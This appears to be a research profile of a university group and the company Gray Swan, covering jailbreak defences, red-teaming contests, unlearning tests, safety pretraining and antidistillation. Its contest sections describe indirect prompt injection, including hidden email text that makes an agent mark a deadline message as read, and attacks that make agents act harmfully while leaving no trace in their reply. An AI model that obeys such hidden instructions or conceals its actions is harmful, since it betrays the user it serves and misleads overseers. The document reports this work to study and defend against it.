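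Voting helps only if each altered copy is likely to defeat the attack. Suppose that happens with probability $p$, independently for each of five copies. The chance that at least three defeat it is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}.$$

With $p = 0.8$, this is about 94 per cent. With $p = 0.4$, it is about 32 per cent, which is worse than using a single altered copy.

The idea for SmoothLLM came from randomized smoothing, as *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Protections in Large Language Models* (2024) points out, but the guarantee is weaker. A smoothing certificate for an image holds against any attack within its radius, while SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that the attack fails once enough characters change. An attacker can look for an attack that still works after those changes. However, SmoothLLM works with any language model and needs no retraining.

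In tests, SmoothLLM gave the best results then known against four automated attacks, including the 2023 attack. It also resisted a version of that attack adapted to defeat it. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that it slightly reduces normal performance. Using five copies also takes about five times as much computation. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) keeps the vote but rewrites the prompt without changing its meaning, which should do less damage to ordinary questions.

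The Penn group also worked on attacks. Patrick Chao, Robey, Wong and others developed PAIR, an automated attack that needs no access to a model's internals. Results for the many new attacks and defences were hard to compare because each team chose its own requests and its own way of judging success. *JailbreakBench* (2024) was meant to fix this by providing a shared set of requests, common scoring rules, an archive of the prompts that earlier attacks produced and a public ranking of attacks and defences. Researchers can run it through cloud services without buying specialised hardware.

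Robey was one of four equal first authors of JailbreakBench and wrote much of the code for testing defences, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. Wong was the last author, and the other co-authors included Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion, who had corrected Wong's account of fast adversarial training. Kolter did not co-write SmoothLLM, PAIR or JailbreakBench, but he influenced them by training Wong and through the earlier work on smoothing.

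Wong has said that Meta, Google and Anthropic used his group's tools, but establishing that the companies adopted them would require confirmation from their own reports.

The two groups came closer together when Robey moved to CMU in September 2024. In June 2025, Robey, Zou, Fredrikson and Kolter published a paper with Robey's former advisers at Penn on attacks against models that control robots.

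### Gray Swan's competitions

Much of this research now reaches AI companies through Gray Swan. The university and the company were already closely linked by 2024, when Zou and Fredrikson worked on circuit breakers at Gray Swan and Kolter took part as an adviser to the company. Gray Swan also lists Wong's and Cohen's early papers with Kolter as part of its research, though they appeared years before the company existed.

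Gray Swan sells Cygnal, which monitors AI systems and blocks dangerous behaviour, and Shade, which attacks them automatically to find weaknesses. It trains both on data from its Arena, a website where people compete for prizes by breaking AI models. The company raised $40 million in May 2026 and had more than 20 customers, according to *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026).

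The Arena opened in September 2024 with contests on chatbots. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Fredrikson told Kahn (2026) that contestants usually broke even the best-defended models within about a day. Later contests have tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. Agents are vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. For example, a marketing email might contain hidden text that makes an agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so its user misses the deadline.

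Gray Swan has published detailed results for two contests on agents:

| | Contest held in March–April 2025 | Contest reported in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The 2025 contest covered direct requests and hidden instructions. An automated judge checked each entry, and contestants could appeal to experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute also sponsored the contest, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which Zou wrote with others from Gray Swan and the institute, reports that contestants made every model commit every type of violation at least once. Hidden instructions succeeded in 27.1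 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for direct requests. Larger and more capable models were not consistently safer.

To succeed in the later contest, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at the lowest rate, 100 independent attempts would have about a 39 per cent chance of at least one success.

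These rates don't show how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause, and real attackers rarely know that much. But contestants also had only one turn, so they couldn't build up an attack over time. Most models ran without the extended reasoning they might use in practice. The two contests used different models, tasks and rules, so comparing their results can't show whether agents became safer in between.

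Zou, Fredrikson and Kolter wrote the 2026 paper with others at Gray Swan and with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, the UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. The paper is less independent because the companies helped to write about how their own models performed. Gray Swan gives each company the attacks on its own models, which the company can use to fix those models, and gives the full data to the two government bodies.

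Gray Swan has continued the contests. In October 2026 it began its largest, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The top contestant in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. The work now requires more technical skill, and Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people were able and willing to do it.

AI companies also use Gray Swan's tests when they release models. Link, writing for Gray Swan, counts 11 recent system cards that cite the company. System cards are the documents in which companies describe a model's abilities and safety tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection AI, where Amos now works, includes Shade and the prompt-injection contest among its tests. Using the tests is firmer evidence of adoption than a citation in a research paper, but it doesn't show that the results changed any company's decision to release a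 model.

The May 2026 funding announcement already lists Kolter as chief scientist and names only him and Fredrikson as founders. Zou is missing from the company's current leadership page, but the March 2026 paper still listed him under Gray Swan, so if he has left, he probably did so after that.

### Kolter's position at OpenAI

Kolter helps run Gray Swan, which tests OpenAI's models, and chairs the OpenAI committee that can stop their release. Wing Venture Capital's *Investing in Gray Swan* presents this as an advantage, describing Kolter as "embedded at the center of frontier AI governance". Wing co-led the May 2026 investment, so it has a financial interest in presenting the connection favourably.

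The two positions could conflict. If Gray Swan found a serious weakness in an OpenAI model, Kolter might have to choose between delaying the release and keeping a customer happy. The committee might also trust Gray Swan's tests more than a competitor's. Other AI companies have reason to worry too, because Gray Swan holds data on how to attack their models and its chief scientist sits on a rival's board. None of this shows that Kolter has acted improperly.

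There is also a case for having someone like Kolter both at a testing company and on OpenAI's board. Few people know as much about attacks on AI models, and a safety committee without that knowledge would depend heavily on what OpenAI's staff told it. Kolter has also argued for outside scrutiny, telling The Bradford Era in 2024, "You can't rely on companies to do all their own auditing." But a testing company is less independent when one of its founders is on the board of a company it tests.

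OpenAI disclosed Kolter's role at Gray Swan when it appointed him, which lets others judge the conflict but doesn't remove it. It is unclear whether Kolter steps aside from decisions that involve Gray Swan's tests or contracts. OpenAI was more explicit about another director's outside work. When Paul Christiano joined the board in 2026, the OpenAI Foundation published a recusal statement covering his role as a senior technical adviser. Hendrycks, who also co-founded Gray Swan, went further by announcing in July 2024 that he would give up his stake, after critics said he could profit from an AI safety bill that his organisation supported.

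## What did the group learn about training data and safety?

Circuit breakers and SmoothLLM are meant to control a model that has already learned how to do harm. Kolter, Lipton, Maini and Schwarzschild worked on an earlier stage, studying how a model's training data determines what it can later repeat, forget or refuse.

Kolter, Lipton and Maini came to this question through more general work on training data. In a 2022 paper, they classified training examples by how a network forgets them when it is then trained on new data. In 2023, they found that memorization often depends on a handful of neurons spread across the network and isn't confined to particular layers.

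Two later papers, with Sachin Goyal and Aditi Raghunathan, were about filtering, or choosing which examples to train on. *T-MARS* dealt with image models that learn to read the text in pictures instead of what the pictures show. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* found that the right amount of filtering depends on the computing power available, because strict filtering leaves fewer examples, and a developer with a lot of computing power would have to repeat them many times.

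### Testing whether a model has forgotten

Researchers can check whether a model has unlearned data by comparing it with one that never saw the data, but training a second large model is usually too expensive. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) made the comparison affordable by using invented people. They had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, then trained two small models on all 4,000 pairs. Since the authors don't exist, the models could have learned about them only from these pairs.

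In a trial run, most of the authors GPT-4 invented were university-educated and born in the 1970s, and their book titles were full of words like "echoes" and "whispers". Maini and colleagues therefore supplied the birthplaces, genres and title words themselves.

The forget set, which a model must unlearn, covers 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and the retain set covers the rest. After unlearning, the model should behave like a "retain model", which was trained only on the retain set.

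TOFU has two main measures. Model utility combines nine scores for how well the model still answers questions about the retained authors, real authors and general facts. It uses a harmonic mean, so one very low score pulls the total close to zero. Forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the retain model. It starts from a "truth ratio" for each question $q$ in the forget set:

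$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(w_i \mid q)^{1/|w_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

Here $\tilde a$ is a reworded version of the right answer, and $w_1$ to $w_5$ are wrong answers in a similar form. $P$ is the probability the model gives an answer, and the exponents correct for length, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). For example, the invented novelist Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction. If the model gives wrong answers such as "romance" about the same probability as the right one, the ratio is near 1. If it still gives the right answer a higher probability, the ratio is lower. A statistical test then compares the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the retain model, and its p-value is the forget quality. A value below 0.05 means the two models are easy to tell apart, so the unlearning has failed.

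Maini and colleagues tried four existing methods, and none worked well. One trained the model to make the right answers less likely, and another trained it to reply that it didn't know. When the task was to forget two authors, the models stayed useful, but forget quality never rose above 0.01 for the larger model, Llama-2-7B. With more authors to forget, some models reached high forget quality but became nearly useless. One answered a question about an author's career with "running running running". The models also lost knowledge they were meant to keep. In one case, accuracy fell most on the retained authors, less on real authors and hardly at all on general facts.

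Scores improved quickly, and by June 2024 *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the two-author task. But Thaker, Hu and colleagues, who also work at CMU, argued in *Position* (2024) that scores on such tests overstate progress. They put two TOFU questions into one prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A model that had forgotten the first author would answer only the second question correctly. In their example, one unlearned model refused to answer either question, and another answered both correctly.

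They also wrote a filter that blocked any exchange containing a forgotten author's name. It blocked at least 99.7 per cent of the forget-set questions and left every retain-set answer intact, although the model hadn't changed. This is a strong objection to judging unlearning by accuracy alone, but a weaker one to TOFU's own measure, because a fixed refusal doesn't match what the retain model would say. The issue mattered because TOFU had become a standard test. TOFU and one other benchmark appeared in 31 per cent of the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 that Thaker and colleagues surveyed, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed".

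Maini, Lipton and Kolter responded to criticism of this kind by testing the measures in *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025). The project put nine unlearning methods, 16 measures and three benchmarks into one software package and released more than 450 models. The researchers made 30 models that had seen the facts to be forgotten and 30 that hadn't, and checked how well 12 of the measures separated the two groups. They also briefly retrained unlearned models on the forgotten facts. If the knowledge returned unusually fast, the model had probably never lost it.

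TOFU's truth ratio was the best of the 12 measures at separating the two groups, scoring 0.95 out of 1, but it scored only 0.43 on the retraining test. The best measure overall was extraction strength, which is based on how much of a text a model must see before it can complete the rest. Dorna and colleagues also ranked eight unlearning methods, but warned that combining the scores differently could change the order considerably. Their stress tests don't include Thaker and colleagues' paired questions, so a method could do well on every stress test and still fail when a user asks about two people at once.

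### Memorization as compression

Unlearning is easier to judge with a clear definition of what it means for a model to have memorized something. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, proposed one with Maini, Lipton and Kolter. The adversarial compression ratio of a text $y$ for a model $M$ is

$$\mathrm{ACR}(M, y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|},$$

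where $x^*$ is the shortest prompt that makes the model reproduce $y$ exactly and $|\cdot|$ counts tokens. If the shortest prompt for a 60-token passage has 12 tokens, the ratio is 60/12 = 5. Schwarzschild and colleagues count a text as memorized if the ratio is above 1, on the reasoning that whatever the prompt doesn't supply must come from the model.

They used the 2023 automated jailbreak attack to search for short prompts. The search starts with five random tokens and adjusts them. If it succeeds, it tries again with one token fewer, and if it fails, it adds five.

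The usual test of memorization gives a model the start of a passage and checks whether it completes the rest word for word. Schwarzschild and colleagues objected that a company can pass this test without removing anything from its model. When they told a Llama 2 chatbot not to give famous quotations, it refused to, but an optimized prompt of nearly the same length as the one needed without that instruction still made it produce one. Another definition, which counts a text as memorized if any prompt can elicit it, is too broad because it includes any text that a user pastes in and asks the model to repeat.

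The ratio showed that some unlearning was mostly superficial. In one experiment on TOFU, after 16 steps of unlearning, a model could no longer complete any of the answers it was meant to forget exactly, but short prompts could still elicit a considerable share of them. Schwarzschild and colleagues also examined a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. It still answered questions about the books when asked in Russian, and almost as much of the text was compressible as before.

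To check that the measure didn't label everything as memorized, they tested it on random tokens and on news articles published after the models were trained, and never found a prompt shorter than the text. By contrast, a model with 1.4 billion parameters (adjustable settings) had memorized almost half of a set of famous quotations.

The main weakness is the search, which may miss the shortest prompt. If an 8-token prompt existed for the 60-token passage, the true ratio would be 7.5 instead of 5. So a high ratio is good evidence of memorization, but a low one doesn't prove that the text is gone. The threshold of 1 is a choice, and a model can exceed it without memorization, for example by counting to 1,000 from a very short prompt. The ratio also ignores close paraphrases, which could matter as much as exact copies when the text is private. Most of the experiments used small open models, because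 the method needs access to a model's internals and knowledge of its training data.

### Safety pretraining

If a model rarely loses what it has learned, a developer has good reason to change what it learns. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, did this for a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. They began by scoring web text for harm from 0 (safe) to 5. They trained a small classifier on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4, and had a second language model score the text independently. They used the higher of the two scores to reduce the amount of harmful text they missed. They chose the second model with some care, since one candidate gave an article about motorised sunglasses a 4 for self-harm and radiation.

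They applied the scores to 600 billion tokens of text and treated it according to how harmful it was:

- **Rewriting.** For text with scores of 1 to 3, a language model wrote new versions that kept the facts and explained the harm. In one case, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The rewritten text came to about 100 billion tokens, in 12 styles that included podcasts and classroom lectures.
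- **Refusals and moral lessons.** Text with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and gives a reason. The team then turned these dialogues into articles about why the behaviour is wrong.
- **Warning tags.** In text flagged as unsafe, they inserted a special tag at random positions, amounting to 5 per cent of the text's length. Safe text never contained the tag, so the model learned to expect it only near harmful material.

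The tags are also useful when the model writes. A method called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations of the answer and repeats these steps:

1. Extend each continuation by one token, in several ways.
2. Calculate how likely the model is to produce the warning tag next.
3. Discard the half with the highest probability of a tag.
4. Keep the most probable of the remaining continuations.

The user never needs to see a tag. Its probability serves as the model's own estimate that the text is becoming harmful.

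Maini and colleagues gave all their models standard safety training after pretraining, and all of them then resisted most harmful requests. Differences appeared when the team trained the models further on school mathematics problems. Attacks on the ordinary model then succeeded nearly four times as often, even though the problems had nothing to do with safety. The table gives the attack success rates after the mathematics training. Each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above.

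| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten text | 33.6% |
| With refusals | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Full method, with warning tags | 8.4% |

The headline improvement, from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent, therefore includes the effect of later fine-tuning. When the team introduced the tags only after pretraining, the rate was about 30 per cent. But fine-tuning on harmless mathematics is a mild test, and these results don't show what would happen if somebody deliberately trained the model to be harmful.

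Removing all the harmful text made the model less safe, probably because that left no examples of how to respond to such material. In Maini and colleagues' own figures, the rewritten text lowered the rate most, by 10.2 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusals and 5.1 for the moral lessons, although they say the lessons brought the largest gain. The order of the additions may also have affected these differences.

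Filtering can work well against biological threats, however. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes models with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had filtered text relevant to such threats out of the training data. The models resisted malicious fine-tuning even after 300 million tokens of that text. The two results are compatible because a model can't easily supply specialist knowledge it lacks. Abuse and fraud mostly require common knowledge, and a model has to recognise such requests to refuse them.

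The safety data had little effect on general ability. Average scores on nine standard tests were 42.8 per cent with unfiltered text and 42.9 per cent with the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. The effect on helpfulness is less clear, because the paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in unnecessary refusals, while its results section reports no such increase.

People from nearly every branch of the group's work on language models contributed to the paper, but Wong, Cohen, Rice and Amos, who had worked on robustness and optimization earlier, did not. Maini's publication list includes Fredrikson as a co-author, but the paper's title page doesn't.

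### When to introduce safety data

The 2025 models received safety data from the start of pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal, Maini, Robey and Kolter tested whether this was the best time. They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten text, refusals and tags at the start, after 20 per cent of training or after 60 per cent. Until then, the models saw only safe text. Another model saw only safe text throughout.

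The best time to introduce safety data depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary generation, starting after 20 or 60 per cent gave the safest models straight after pretraining, and about 20 per cent was best once the models had trained on mathematics. With SafeBeam, starting immediately was usually best, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant, but SafeBeam resisted the 2023 automated attack better when the safety data came later. Under ordinary generation, the model that saw only safe text was the least safe after pretraining, which agrees with the 2025 result.

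An earlier start also means more safety data in total, so the effects of timing and quantity are hard to separate. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data didn't consistently make models safer, which suggests that timing itself has an effect. They offer only hypotheses about why. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites the study as evidence that earlier safety interventions make models more robust, but doesn't mention that starting later had an advantage under ordinary generation.

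Other researchers have also found that the early part of training matters. In one experiment in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), the share of misaligned text fell from 80 to 5 per cent during pretraining. After fine-tuning, the model behaved as badly as one that had seen a high share throughout. When the share started low and rose, the model did about as well as one that had seen little misaligned text at any stage. This fits Sam and colleagues' finding that an initial period of safe text can help. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) takes a simpler approach, adding synthetic text about well-behaved AI to an ordinary training mix, apparently without needing to filter the rest.

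### Making outputs harder to copy

A model's answers can themselves become training data. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", usually for much less than the teacher cost, and the student often doesn't inherit the teacher's safety behaviour. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, changed how the teacher chooses its words so that its answers would make poor training data. Schwarzschild, Robey and Kolter were among the co-authors. The teacher's owner doesn't know which student will copy it, so the method uses a substitute. For each possible next token $t$, it estimates the harm $\Delta(t)$ that training on $t$ would do to the substitute's performance. The teacher then chooses $t$ with probability proportional to

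$$\exp\left(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p(t) + \lambda\,\Delta(t)\right),$$

where $p(t)$ is its usual probability for $t$, $\tau$ controls randomness and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the harm gets. In one test, the teacher still got 70 per cent of questions right while its answers left the student worse than before it had trained on them. Making the teacher's answers more random had the same effect only when its own accuracy fell to 20 per cent.

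This protection also gives ordinary users worse answers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that when the teacher's accuracy drops by 20 per cent, the student's drops by about 40 per cent. The protection may also fail once students go on to learn by trial and error, as the title of *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) indicates. That paper includes the method among its tests.

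*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) adapts the technique to detect copying instead of preventing it. A secret key marks some of the possible next tokens as "green" at each point in a text, and the teacher slightly favours them. A student trained on the teacher's answers learns the same preference. Earlier fingerprints favoured all green tokens equally, while this one concentrates on those a student is most likely to absorb.

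To check a suspect model, the owner measures its average probability $g$ of choosing a green token in $n$ different contexts. If a fraction $\gamma$ of all tokens is green, the chance of a result at least this high from a model that never copied is at most

$$p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $n = 10{,}000$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $g = 0.52$, this is about 0.0003. On mathematics problems, at the same teacher accuracy, the new method gave a $p$ of 0.01 and the older one gave 0.09. At a threshold of 0.01, the test could still flag about one in 100 innocent models, so an owner would need stronger evidence before accusing a competitor.
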